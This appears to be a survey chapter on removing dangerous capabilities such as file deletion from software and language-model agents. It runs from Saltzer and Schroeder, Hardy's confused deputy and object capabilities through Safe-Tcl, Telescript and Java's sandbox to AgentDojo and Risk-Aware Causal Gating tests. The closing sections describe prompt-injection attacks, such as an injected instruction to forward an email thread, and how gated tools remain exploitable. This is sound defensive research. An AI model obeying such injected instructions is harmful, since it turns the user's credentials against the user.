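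The agent's designer had blocked a program by name, but the agent's account could still delete the files, and the agent would run any command that it did not recognize as destructive. If the agent had run commands under an account without permission to delete them, the renamed program would have failed, because the operating system checks the account's permissions regardless of the program's name.

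The refusal relied on a denylist, which permits everything except what it names, whereas an allowlist permits only what it names. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended allowlists in a 1975 paper on computer security, in a list of design principles that Levchenko (2017) reproduced for students in *Principles*. Saltzer and Schroeder expected designers of any large system to overlook something. If a designer leaves a harmless command off an allowlist, the user soon finds that it does not work and complains, but when a dangerous command is missing from a denylist, everything works normally and nobody may notice until the damage is done.

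An allowlist of names would have rejected the intruder's program only if its name wasn't already on the list. If the user had already approved a real backup program with that name, the intruder could have tried to replace it with their own. One broad entry also makes the whole list broad. If the list includes a program that runs scripts, the agent can do whatever a script can do.

Because this agent's job includes removing old files, the designer could not withhold deletion altogether, but could split the job between two programs. One would delete old files from a single directory on a schedule and accept no commands. The other would accept commands but be unable to delete files. The user could no longer ask the agent to delete files elsewhere, which seems a minor inconvenience.

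### Six places to remove a capability

Someone can take deletion away from an agent in at least six places. The table applies them to the survey agent.

| Place | Who controls it | Who can verify the removal | What would put deletion back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | The developer | Anyone who can read the code and confirm that it is the version running | An update, or a software library that can delete |
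| The programming language | The designers of the language | Specialists who review the language and the program that runs it | An extension that calls the operating system directly |
| The runtime, which executes the agent | Whoever runs the agent | The same party, by testing the sandbox | A changed setting or a flaw in the sandbox |
| The agent's credentials | The client, who issues the account | The client, by checking the account's rights | A broader account, or a password the agent finds in a file |
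| The tools offered to the agent | The developer or the consultant | Anyone who can see the full list and the code behind each tool | A new tool, or one that runs any command |
| The host's interface | The client | The client, by testing each operation it offers | A new operation, or another way into the server |

Removing a capability from the code takes the least effort, but the client has to trust the developer's claim that it is gone. Heckman and Wobbrock noted that a server's owner has good reason to inspect a visiting agent thoroughly. A small client is unlikely to have the skill to do this, and reading a language-model agent's code would do little to show whether the capability is gone.

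Removing an operation from a language protects against uninspected code, because a program cannot use an operation that its language does not have. In the 1990s, Safe-Tcl and Java limited what programs from elsewhere could do in roughly this way. This protection works only if every route from the language to the operating system is closed, including routes through extensions written in other languages.

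Who is responsible for the runtime depends on the kind of system. A mobile agent runs on the client's server, so the client can sandbox it. A language-model agent usually runs on computers that the consultant or a model provider controls. A sandbox there protects those computers, but it doesn't protect the client's server if the agent can still send commands to that server.

The party who would lose the files can both remove the capability and check that it is gone in only two places, the credentials and the host's interface. Removals there also hold when the developer changes the agent or replaces the model. But credentials need upkeep because certificates usually expire. Heckman and Wobbrock warned that a remote agent can cause unexpected problems if its certificate suddenly runs out. An administrator tired of renewals may issue a broader and longer-lasting certificate than the survey needs.

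The client's host has to check every request against its rules. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation, and were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the client withdraws the agent's deletion rights during a visit, a host that relies on an earlier check will still allow the agent to delete.

Removing deletion in two places is safer than removing it in one. Saltzer and Schroeder made a related argument for locks that need two keys. Different people can hold the keys, so no single accident or breach of trust opens the lock. If the developer offers no delete tool and the client's account gives no permission to delete, two organizations have to make separate mistakes before the agent can delete a file, and neither measure hinders the survey.

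### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder valued least privilege, another of their principles, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not caught on.

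Least privilege and designing out a hazard give the same result for the survey agent, but they differ for White's agent, whose job is to delete old files. Least privilege would confine it to the right directory, but the hazard would remain there.

Even a program with few privileges can misuse them on behalf of someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write the debugging output there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

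The billing information was lost even though no program deleted anything. The user did not need permission to write to the billing file, because the compiler had that permission. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which it was using.

Hardy considered having the compiler check the file names it received. It could not reject every name in another directory, because users often wanted their output elsewhere. Rejecting names in its own directory would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating with each new one. Tymshare let programs choose between two authorities, but some soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

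Stricter permissions would have solved part of the problem. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics.

The survey agent is in a similar position when it reads a client's log files. It holds the consultant's credentials and reads text that other people wrote, and an attacker who uses prompt injection tries to make it use those credentials for the attacker's purpose. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the software security company Semgrep, predicts that networks of AI agents will produce confused deputies very rapidly. The problem is probably harder to fix in a language model than in a compiler. A programmer could rewrite the compiler to keep the two authorities apart,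 but a language model receives the consultant's instructions and the log text in one input.

### Object capabilities

Hardy's solution was to pass references instead of names. Tymshare would give the compiler a reference that identified the statistics file and authorized the compiler to write to it, and each user would supply a similar reference for the debugging output. A user who had no such reference to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. Such a reference is a capability in Miller and Shapiro's narrow sense, and the term "object capability" avoids confusion with the ordinary sense of the word.

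The idea goes back to *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), in which Dennis and Van Horn proposed giving each computation a list of the objects it could use and what it could do with each. A computation might be allowed to read a block of stored data, or to both read and write it. A separate mark showed whether the computation owned the block, which allowed it to delete the block. A designer could thus let a computation write to a block but not delete it, although the computation could still destroy the content by overwriting it.

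*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) compares two Unix commands that can copy a file. *cp* receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. *cat* can do the same job with two files that the user's shell has already opened, one for reading and one for writing, and needs no other access. In practice, Unix runs both commands with all of the user's authority, so *cat* has far more authority than it needs.

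Programmers can make the same distinction inside a program. Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), gives an example in which a function creates a hidden number and two objects that share it. One object can only add one to the number, and the other can only subtract one. Code that holds only the first object cannot lower the number, because that object has no operation for it. A developer could likewise give the survey agent an object that lists and reads the client's files but has no operation that changes them.

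This works only if, as Miller explained, the language prevents a program from forging a reference, looking into another object's private data or communicating through hidden shared variables. C++ fails the first condition because a program can turn an ordinary number into a memory address and use whatever is there. In C++, an object without a delete operation is therefore little protection against hostile code, although it may still prevent an honest mistake.

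### Checking that a capability is gone

How a system grants rights partly determines whether anyone can verify that a capability has been removed. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system as a table in which each user or program has a row, each object has a column, and each cell lists the row's rights to that object. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. The starting table is unsafe for a right, such as the right to delete, if some sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that did not have it. The definition of designing out has the same form as this definition of unsafe.

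They proved that no algorithm can decide this question for every such system. For the proof, they constructed a system whose table imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each row stands for one square of the machine's tape, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can tell whether an arbitrary system leaks.

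The result doesn't rule out checking individual systems. If every command makes only one change, the shortest leak takes at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, *s* the number of users and programs, and *o* the number of objects. With 4 kinds of right, 2 programs and 10 objects, that is 133. A checker would have finitely many sequences to consider, though checking them might take a long time. Harrison and colleagues admitted that such systems are unrealistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, mentions a more elaborate system from the same year in which a check takes time proportional to the system's size.

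The client can avoid this difficulty by ensuring that no command available to the survey agent changes anyone's rights. The agent then ends its visit with the same rights it had at the start, so the client needs to read only one row of the table. An administrator could still grant the right to delete, but Harrison and colleagues recommended leaving such trusted people out of the analysis, since otherwise almost every system would count as unsafe.

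A table of rights would not have revealed the problem at Tymshare. The user never acquired a right to the billing file, so the table would have looked the same before and after the loss. In *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments*, Murray and Lowe criticized conventional safety analysis for the same flaw, since it finds the permissions a program can acquire but misses the effects the program can cause indirectly.

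Miller's thesis offers a way to include indirect effects. A program's eventual authority depends on how every other program behaves, which is generally too complicated to calculate, but an analyst can calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. In Miller's notation,

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

where EA is the eventual authority. TA is what the program could bring about if every program it can reach, directly or through others, did anything its permissions allowed. BA is a smaller set that takes into account what some of those programs actually do. If deletion is outside either of the larger sets, the agent cannot cause it.

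Suppose the survey agent has no permission to delete files but can send messages to the host's cleanup program, which has that permission. Deletion is in TA, and the client cannot rule it out. If someone reads the cleanup program's code and finds that it deletes only its own temporary files, whatever message it receives, deleting the client's other files is outside BA. The client can then let the agent keep using the program.

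Such an analysis relies on programs that behave predictably, and a language model does not. It is prudent to assume that the model may make any call it has access to, and to base the argument on the fixed programs around it. Training a model to be less likely to delete files lowers the risk, but the model still has the authority to delete them.

### The labor of specifying authority

A common objection is that fine-grained authority takes too much work to specify. If an agent has 10 tools and works on 200 servers with 50 directories each, an administrator would have to make 100,000 decisions to set whether each tool may act on each directory. Few administrators would make them all, and many would give the agent access to everything.

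Miller and colleagues noted that a sandbox with fixed rules requires somebody to know in advance what a program will need, and that the need changes as the program runs. If the sandbox asks the user for more authority each time, the user faces many dialog boxes. The researchers proposed granting authority along with each request. When a user picks a file in a window, that choice can give the program access to that file and no other, so the user does no extra work. They reported two working systems that used this approach, CapDesk and Polaris. Hardy had also found that systems built on object capabilities were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because one mechanism replaced many special-purpose ones. Hardy's employer sold such a system, so this assessment is not neutral.

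Granting authority with each request works well when the user points to a particular file. It helps less when a user tells a language-model agent to tidy up a server, because the user wants the agent to decide which files to delete. The agent could list files for the user to approve, with each approval granting authority over one file, but that would bring back much of the work the user hoped to avoid, along with the usual weaknesses of confirmation.

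The objection is much weaker against removing a whole kind of action. A single rule making the agent's account read-only covers all 10,000 directories and any that the clients add later, and an administrator can write it without knowing what the directories contain. Writing rules is laborious when the agent must delete some files and spare others.

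## What earlier mobile-agent systems left out

### The Xerox worms

Xerox's research center in Palo Alto had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and many of them sat idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) described programs that spread across the idle machines to use their spare computing power. Each part of a worm, called a segment, ran on one computer and communicated with the others. If a segment disappeared, the rest found another idle computer and loaded the program onto it.

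People sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle Alto, and Shoch and Hupp expected users to regard writing to it as "a profoundly antisocial act", so they left the disk driver, the software that operates a disk, out of every worm. This let them assure users that a worm was no riskier to a disk than the memory test that idle Altos already ran. They knew of no worm that had tried to write to a local disk.

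Leaving out the disk driver did little to limit the worms, because none of the five applications needed a local disk. One worm fetched a cartoon from a file server and displayed it on screens around the building. Another telephoned users at times they had chosen, and kept a copy of its call list in every segment so that a single crash would not lose it. A third tested network connections among as many as 120 machines. The same method would not suit the consultant's survey agent, because removing the disk driver would stop it from reading the server's settings as well as from deleting a client's files.

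The assurance also covered only local disks. As Shoch and Hupp acknowledged, a worm could still reach files on the network's file servers, so a user who kept documents there had to rely on the servers' own protection.

The missing driver did not prevent a different kind of accident. One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and the next morning they found dozens of machines crashed. Whenever someone restarted a machine's memory test, the worm took over the machine, loaded its program and crashed it again. Some of the machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved. They had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop, a special network packet that made every worm halt. The packet worked, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

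The worms' developers could not design out this hazard, because a worm had to load itself onto other computers to do its job, so they added guards. A monitoring program could shrink or shut down a worm that grew too large, and a segment that repeatedly received no messages from the others would destroy itself. After the first tests, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

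Nobody could restart an Alto over the network unless the program running on it accepted the request, so a worm could not throw a user off a machine. But somebody had to restart a crashed Alto by hand, because it had no program running to accept the request.

### Safe-Tcl

Shoch and Hupp wrote their own worms, so they knew what was in them. By the early 1990s, programmers wanted computers to run code from strangers. In 1992, Nathaniel Borenstein and Marshall Rose built the first version of Safe-Tcl, for email messages that contained small programs in the scripting language Tcl. A Tcl script needs an interpreter, a program that reads the script's commands and carries them out. *Safe Tcl* (Levy and Ousterhout, 1995) explains that Borenstein and Rose used one interpreter with every command and ran incoming scripts in a second, which had no commands for using files or starting other programs.

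Ousterhout, the creator of Tcl, conceded in *Evaluating Untrusted Scripts*, the slides for a 1993 lecture, that a restricted interpreter of this kind "won't be able to do much that's useful". He proposed that the trusted interpreter should perform limited versions of the missing operations on a script's behalf, but admitted that these "safe calls" were hard to write and certify, and that a powerful system would need many of them.

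Sun Microsystems developed the idea further. *The Safe-Tcl Security Model* (Levy, Demailly and colleagues, 1998) describes Sun's version, in which the restricted interpreter still contains the dangerous commands but hides them from the script. The trusted interpreter can replace a hidden command with a substitute, called an alias. When the script uses the alias, the trusted interpreter checks the request and carries it out only if it is acceptable. One alias, for example, opens network connections only to listed computers.

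Tcl's website gives the basic rules for scripts in web pages, which ran in a browser plug-in.

| Ordinary ability | What a visiting script had instead |
|---|---|
| Open any file | Read-only access to Tcl's own script library, and scratch files that the plug-in deleted when the script ended |
| Write any amount to a file | Up to 100 kilobytes |
| Inspect and manage files | Four operations on the text of a file name, such as finding its extension |
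| List the files in a directory | Nothing |
| Run another program | Nothing |
| Open a network connection | Nothing |

The measure in the third row removed the option to delete. The alias for file commands accepted only the four operations on its allowlist and returned an error for anything else.

Under these rules the survey agent could not delete a client's files, but it also could not do the survey, because it could not list directories or read settings. The client would have to write an alias for each task and make sure that each alias checked file names properly. Aliases run in the trusted interpreter, which can do anything, so a carelessly written one would be a confused deputy like the Tymshare compiler.

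Aliases added little running time. Levy and colleagues found that an empty procedure took 7 microseconds when a script called it directly and 11 through an alias. Reversing a ten-item list took 213 microseconds directly and 228 through an alias. The greater burden was writing the aliases, which took skill.

The plug-in still did not limit how much processor time or memory a script could use, and a script could cover the whole screen with windows. Levy and colleagues considered such attacks annoying but less harmful than the loss or theft of data, because they usually did no permanent damage. They did not try to eliminate every risk because they thought doing so would leave scripts unable to do anything useful.

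### Policies that are safe only separately

Levy and colleagues grouped aliases into named policies. The "home" policy let a script contact the computer it came from and store a little data on the user's machine. The "outside" policy let a script fetch pages from one news site. Administrators decided which scripts could use which policies. A script could choose one policy and could not change it while running.

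This restriction existed because two abilities that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A script that can both read private files and communicate with outside computers can send those files to a stranger, which it couldn't do with only one of these abilities.

In the notation for designing out a hazard, suppose that *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the actions two policies allow. Even if

*R*(*S*, *A*₁) ∩ *H* = ∅ and *R*(*S*, *A*₂) ∩ *H* = ∅

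it does not follow that

*R*(*S*, *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂) ∩ *H* = ∅

because a script with both sets of actions can reach states that neither set reaches alone.

Two policies can together let a script destroy a client's file, even if neither policy would alone. Suppose one policy gives a script a scratch file, which the interpreter deletes by name when the script ends, and another lets a script rename files but not overwrite any. A script with both could rename its scratch file, give the client's file the scratch file's original name, and end. The interpreter would then delete the client's file.

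The number of combinations of two or more features to check grows quickly, from four in a policy with three features to 1,013 in a policy with ten. Levy and colleagues therefore preferred many small policies to one large one. Their rule did not stop two scripts with different policies from working together. One could read a file and signal its contents to the other, perhaps by varying how heavily it used the processor. To limit such leaks, Safe-Tcl by default kept untrusted scripts away from an organization's internal network.

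Some legitimate programs need the combination that Levy and colleagues wanted to prevent. The survey agent, for example, has to read a client's settings and send a report to the consultant. Withholding permission to delete files protects them from loss, but the client still has to trust the agent with their contents.

### Telescript's permits

White's company, General Magic, sold Telescript as a language for mobile agents. Telescript had no operations that acted directly on a host's memory or disk. Luis Valente of General Magic at first argued that it was safer than compiled languages because an interpreter ran it. Readers objected, and in *Safety in Telescript, Part Deux*, Valente (1994) agreed that interpretation gives no protection by itself. The protection came from the lack of direct operations on memory and disk. A Telescript program could still interact with other applications on the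 host, and those applications could use the disk.

Each agent also carried a permit. Some entries gave it the right to use an instruction, such as the one for creating more agents. Others set limits, such as how long the agent could exist, how large it could grow and how much computing it could do. Valente explained in an earlier message, reproduced in the mailing-list post *More crypto in real life* (1994), that these limits protected users as well as hosts, because the user had to pay for whatever a runaway agent consumed.

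White says that an agent's owner, the place it was visiting, and the operator of that part of the network could each assign it a permit. The agent could do only what all three permits allowed. For example, if they allowed it 600, 120 and 300 seconds, it had 120 seconds. Telescript blocked an agent that tried to use a forbidden instruction and destroyed one that exceeded a permitted amount.

Sudden destruction could waste an agent's errand, so the agent could set itself a tighter limit that triggered a notification instead. White gave the example of a shopping agent that allowed itself 90% of its time and computing for shopping and kept the rest for the journey home.

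Permits did little to limit file deletion. The lecture slides *Telescript agents* list permit entries such as age, priority and the rights to travel and to create agents, but none for files. White left control of files to the file server, so an agent could delete any file its owner could, and the permit limited only how long the agent could run. At 100 deletions a second, an agent allowed to run for 120 seconds could delete 12,000 files.

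Telescript's protected references were a better tool for this purpose, because they let an agent read an object but not change it. In White's shopping example, a warehouse gave its own agents an ordinary reference to its catalog and gave visitors a protected one, so a visitor could look up a price but not lower it. A client could likewise have given the survey agent protected references to its settings. Unlike a permit, a protected reference limited the agent to reading however long it stayed, but the client's programmer had to remember to protect each reference.

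Gray, Kotz and colleagues (1998) reported in *D'Agents* that General Magic later sold Telescript as part of a web-server package and then withdrew it from the market.

### Java's sandbox and Security Manager

Java brought this kind of restriction to ordinary web users. A web page could contain an applet, a small Java program that the browser downloaded and ran in a sandbox, without access to the user's files. Java's standard library still contained a command for deleting files, but the command first ran a check in a component called the Security Manager. This check, *checkDelete*, was specific to deletion, and an ordinary applet failed it.

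The first version of Java made this practical because its library was small and the rule was simple. The library had only eight main packages, according to *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java. Under that rule, programs already on the computer could do everything, but applets from elsewhere could not access protected resources.

The rule was too strict for many useful programs. A text editor that ran as an applet, for example, could not save a document. Java's developers therefore introduced signed applets, which carried a digital signature identifying their author. If the user trusted the author, the applet could use the same resources as a program on the computer. An editor that only needed to save one document could then also delete all the others.

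Microsoft's ActiveX relied on signatures alone and placed no restrictions on a program once the user had accepted it. Levy and colleagues objected that a signature shows who wrote a program but not whether that person is trustworthy. A signature is even less help against accidents, because a reputable company can also write a program that deletes the wrong file.

Java 1.2 replaced the all-or-nothing choice with detailed permissions. It separated reading, writing and deleting, so an administrator could let a program read a directory without letting it delete anything there.

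Few developers used these permissions. As OpenJDK explained, anyone who turned on the Security Manager to control one kind of action had to grant permission for every other protected action the program performed. A developer who wanted only to prevent deletion could not write that single rule in a policy file. Some developers wrote a custom Security Manager that refused one operation, to stop add-ons from shutting down the whole program, but most found it easier to grant every permission.

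The detail also burdened Java's own developers. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley counted more than 1,000 library methods that had to check for permission, and more than 1,200 that had to use stronger permissions than the program calling them. Even getting the local time could require stronger permissions, because the library had to read a time-zone file that the program might not be allowed to open. OpenJDK also found the problem with combinations that Levy and colleagues had described, since some permissions allowed a series of operations that were each safe but together had an unsafe result.

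Meanwhile, applets disappeared. In 2018, Oracle's version of Java stopped including the browser plug-in that ran them. OpenJDK marked the Security Manager for removal in Java 17 (2021) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (2025). According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a later release will remove what is left of the Security Manager's programming interface.

Mullan and Buckley reported that the warnings in Java 17 had caused hardly any discussion, and that most of the few applications still using the Security Manager gave their code every permission. Java's maintainers had an obvious interest in dropping a component that took so much work, but the lack of protest suggests they were right that few people used it. The maintainers advised developers to restrict a whole Java program from outside, with the operating system or a container, which isolates a program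 from the rest of the computer.

The Security Manager's history supports the earlier point that specifying authority takes a lot of work, since few people were willing to describe what each program and all its libraries needed.

### Rules for an agent that can still delete

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) restricted the plans an agent could make with its file commands instead of removing the commands. In their example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents. An agent without a delete command could not make this mistake, but it would have few ways to free space.

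Weld and Etzioni proposed a type of rule called *dont-disturb*. The rule for this case is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

where ∨ means "or". For every *f*, either a copy is on backup tape or the file still exists, and the agent must not change that. More exactly, let *W*₀ describe the world before the agent starts and *W*ⱼ the world after its *j*th action. A plan of *n* actions obeys dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every particular case *C*θ of the condition *C*, such as the case of one named file,

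if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ for every *j* from 1 to *n*

where ⊨ means that the statement on the right is true in the world on the left. The agent must not do new damage, but it does not have to repair damage that was there before.

Before adding an action to its plan, the agent checks whether the action would break a rule. If it would, the agent has four options:

1. accept the action if the forbidden effect was already true at the start;
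2. if the effect occurs only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false;
3. do something else that keeps the rule true, such as copying the file to tape;
4. reject the action and look for another plan.

Suppose the agent considers deleting *paper.tex*, which has no backup. The first option fails because the file exists, and the second fails because deleting a file always removes it. The agent therefore has to copy the file to tape or leave it alone. If it can free enough space only by destroying valuable files, it must refuse the user's order.

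A weaker type of rule, *restore*, covers tidiness. An agent that uncompresses old mail to search it should compress it again afterwards. Dont-disturb rules take priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore rules.

Each check is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects an action has multiplied by the number of conditions in the rule. Weld and Etzioni rejected the alternative of scoring every possible outcome, because an agent looking for the best plan might have to examine them all. Their method can still be slow if the rules exclude the obvious plans and the agent has to search much longer for a safe one.

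The third option, Wobbrock's copy-first guard, came four years earlier. It gives up less usefulness than removal, since the agent refuses to delete only when it cannot do so safely. In the agent's model of the world, no permitted plan leads to the loss of a file, so the guard meets the definition of designing out within that model. But the real computer may not match the model. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has a predictable result. None of these assumptions holds on a client's server. Someone might edit a file after the agent copies it but before the agent deletes it, and the new version would be lost.

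The rule also protects only the conditions it specifies, so if the agent overwrote *paper.tex* with nonsense, the file would still exist and the rule would still be satisfied. Weld and Etzioni offered their rules as an illustration rather than a finished design, and listed the assumption of complete information among the problems still to solve. An agent that cannot delete or overwrite files does not need complete information to avoid destroying them.

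### Why mobile agents did not spread

Published explanations of why mobile agents failed give little weight to the possibility that hosts made them too weak to be useful. If hosts had done so, removing hazards by design would have a poor record. In *Mobile Agents*, Vigna (2004) gave ten reasons for the failure, mostly from personal experience of building and testing agents. Four are about engineering: agents performed poorly and were hard to design, develop and test. Two are about the lack of common software and a common language on the hosts. The other four are about security.

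One of Vigna's ten reasons for the failure of mobile agents is that hosts found it hard to decide what an agent should be allowed to do. An agent has a developer, a person who signed its code, a person who sent it and a host it last visited, and each might deserve a different level of trust. Vigna expected that rules covering all of them would be so complicated that administrators would make mistakes. This is the closest any of the ten comes to a complaint that hosts restricted agents too tightly, but like the complaint about Java, it is about the work of setting restrictions rather than the abilities agents lost.

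Two of the security problems concern harm to the agent. A malicious host can change an agent's code, and an agent cannot keep a secret, such as a key for signing contracts, from the computer that runs it. Levy and Ousterhout had called it fundamentally impossible to protect a program from the software that executes it. Removing a hazardous function from the agent's own code is therefore a weaker safeguard. A survey agent might leave the consultant without a delete function, only for the first client's server to add one before the agent reaches the second client. The second client would be safe only if its own server also blocked the agent from deleting files.

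D'Agents, a mobile-agent system that Gray and colleagues built at Dartmouth College, used Safe-Tcl and Java's Security Manager to limit what visiting agents could do. A host gave an agent its owner's full rights only if the host could confirm who the owner was. Once an agent had visited a host outside its home group, the next host could not rule out tampering, so it either turned the agent away or treated it as anonymous. An anonymous agent could do little more than read certain libraries.

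This restriction took away much of the benefit of travelling. An agent that visits *k* hosts in turn and comes home crosses the network *k* + 1 times. Sending a separate agent to each host and waiting for its results takes 2*k* transfers, or 20 instead of 11 for ten hosts. Gray and colleagues acknowledged that their rule brought back some of the network traffic that mobile agents were meant to avoid. They added that many agents never leave a trusted group of machines and that many others can work anonymously. The consultant's agent could do neither, because the consultant's clients have no reason to trust one another's servers and an anonymous agent could not read their settings.

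Reputation was another obstacle. Roth observed in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents* (2004) that the only mobile agents to have spread widely were malicious software. Vigna pointed out that any system that let helpful agents move between hosts could help harmful worms do the same. A host's owner could simply refuse all visiting agents, and lost little by doing so when few useful ones existed.

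Some developers thought the idea was sound but the approach was wrong. In *Mobile agents*, Johansen (2004) argued that the technology had received the wrong kind of attention and was still immature, but might be useful on a larger scale once web services were common. Developers at the University of Coimbra in Portugal reported in *Providing Applications With Mobile Agent Technology* that industrial partners were building their agents into commercial products for telecommunications and network management, but did not consider the technology ready for mainstream software. NIST, the American standards agency, withdrew its 1999 guidance, *Mobile Agent Security*, in 2018.

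These are all opinions of people who built such systems, and nobody appears to have measured how many users looser restrictions would have attracted. The success of other mobile code is better evidence. Vigna noted that browsers commonly downloaded JavaScript programs and that clients commonly sent database queries to servers. JavaScript in a web page has no general power to delete the user's files, yet it became a normal part of the web because most pages don't need that power. A database query can delete records if the user's account allows it. Both spread despite this difference, so restriction alone is unlikely to explain why mobile agents failed. The more important reason was probably that simpler designs could do the same work.

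## Controlled tests with language-model agents

Nobody measured how much useful work mobile agents lost when hosts restricted them. Language-model agents are easier to study because a researcher can give an agent the same task twice, once with a dangerous tool and once without it, and count the harm and the unfinished work. In most of these tests, the harm comes from prompt injection, and the researcher checks whether the agent followed the injected instruction and whether it still did what its user asked.

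### Choosing tools before the work starts

Many of the tests use the same set of tasks, from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* simulates an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank, and includes 97 tasks such as paying a bill or counting a day's appointments. It combines these tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 attack cases.

One defense tested was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model selects the tools needed for the user's request, and the agent can use only those. An agent asked to summarize emails gets the tool that reads email but not the one that sends it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases with the filter, down from about half without it. The filter worked well because in many cases the user's task only required reading data, while the attack required changing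 or sending something.

Debenedetti and colleagues also noted that the filter fails when the agent learns which tools it needs only from the result of an earlier step, or when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases. If a user gives the agent several tasks in a row, an attacker could also inject an instruction to wait until the agent has the right tool.

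### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

A tool filter selects the agent's tools once, at the start. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposed a method called Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which selects tools again at every step and applies stricter conditions to dangerous ones.

Each tool has a risk label and a description of the facts it needs before it can run and the facts it establishes. Tools that only read or search are low risk. Tools that make reversible changes to the user's own data, such as moving a file, are medium risk. Tools that transfer money, or whose effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, are high risk, so deleting a file and sending an email both count as high. Two people labeled the tools, and the higher label applied where they disagreed.

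Medium-risk and high-risk tools also have authorization conditions. The agent can see such a tool only if

*R*ᵢ ⊆ *s*ₜ and α*ᵢ* ⊆ *s*ₜ

where *s*ₜ is the set of facts established by step *t*, *R*ᵢ the facts that tool *i* needs in order to run, and α*ᵢ* the facts that authorize its use.

To decide which tool should come next, the method compares the possible paths to the user's goal and takes the one with the lowest score:

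score(π) = Σ *c*ᵢ + λ Σ risk(ρ*ᵢ*)

Both sums run over the tools on path π. The cost *c*ᵢ was 1 for every tool in the tests. The penalty risk(ρ*ᵢ*) is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. The operator sets λ according to how much weight risk should carry.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal in one step with a high-risk tool or in four steps with low-risk tools, and it picks the path with the lower score. The risky path scores 1 + 4λ, where 4 is the penalty for the high-risk tool and λ is the weight on that penalty. The safe path scores 4. At λ = 0.5 the agent picks the risky path, which scores 3, and at λ = 2 it picks the safe path because the risky one scores 9. The choice switches at λ = 0.75, which is the three extra steps divided by the penalty of 4.

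If the next tool on the chosen path lacks authorization, the method hides that tool and shows one that can establish the missing fact. If none exists, the method stops and escalates to a person.

Iyer and Babu illustrated the method with a request to write and send a reply to Dana's email about the budget. At the start, the agent had only the folder and the sender's name.

1. The agent sees the search tool and finds the message.
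2. It sees the reading tool and opens the message, which establishes the fact "recipient confirmed".
3. It sees the drafting tool and writes the reply.
4. With a draft and a confirmed recipient, it sees the sending tool and sends the reply.

If Dana's message contains an injected instruction to forward the thread to a stranger, the agent reads it at step 2, when it has no tool for sending. But the instruction is still in the model's input at step 4, when the sending tool is available, and the gate does not check the address. Iyer and Babu acknowledged that the method does not prevent misuse of a tool after authorization. If the user had asked only for a summary, the sending tool would never have appeared, because no path to the goal would have included sending.

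In the tests, deletion required the fact "deletion approved", but reading a file was enough to establish that fact, without any person approving anything. This resembles Wobbrock's idea of having an agent read each file before deleting it and save anything valuable, except that the tests required only the reading.

### What gating prevented and what it cost

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools. They designed 80 of the tasks to make a risky tool look useful before it was authorized, and attacked each of those with three differently worded injections.

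| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible at each step, on average | Injected commands that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten closest matches to the request | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool able to run at that step | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next tool on the shortest path, whatever its risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
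| Gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

The agent in this test was a simple program that obeyed an injected command whenever it could see the tool the command required. Both the 100% in the first row and the zeros in the last two therefore follow from the design, since no agent can call an absent tool. The completion rate is more informative because it could have turned out differently. At λ = 0.5, half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed because of a badly chosen setting rather than the hidden tools. The method chose a short path through a tool that the agent was not authorized to see, and the agent got stuck. At λ = 2, the method chose the longer path and the agent finished.

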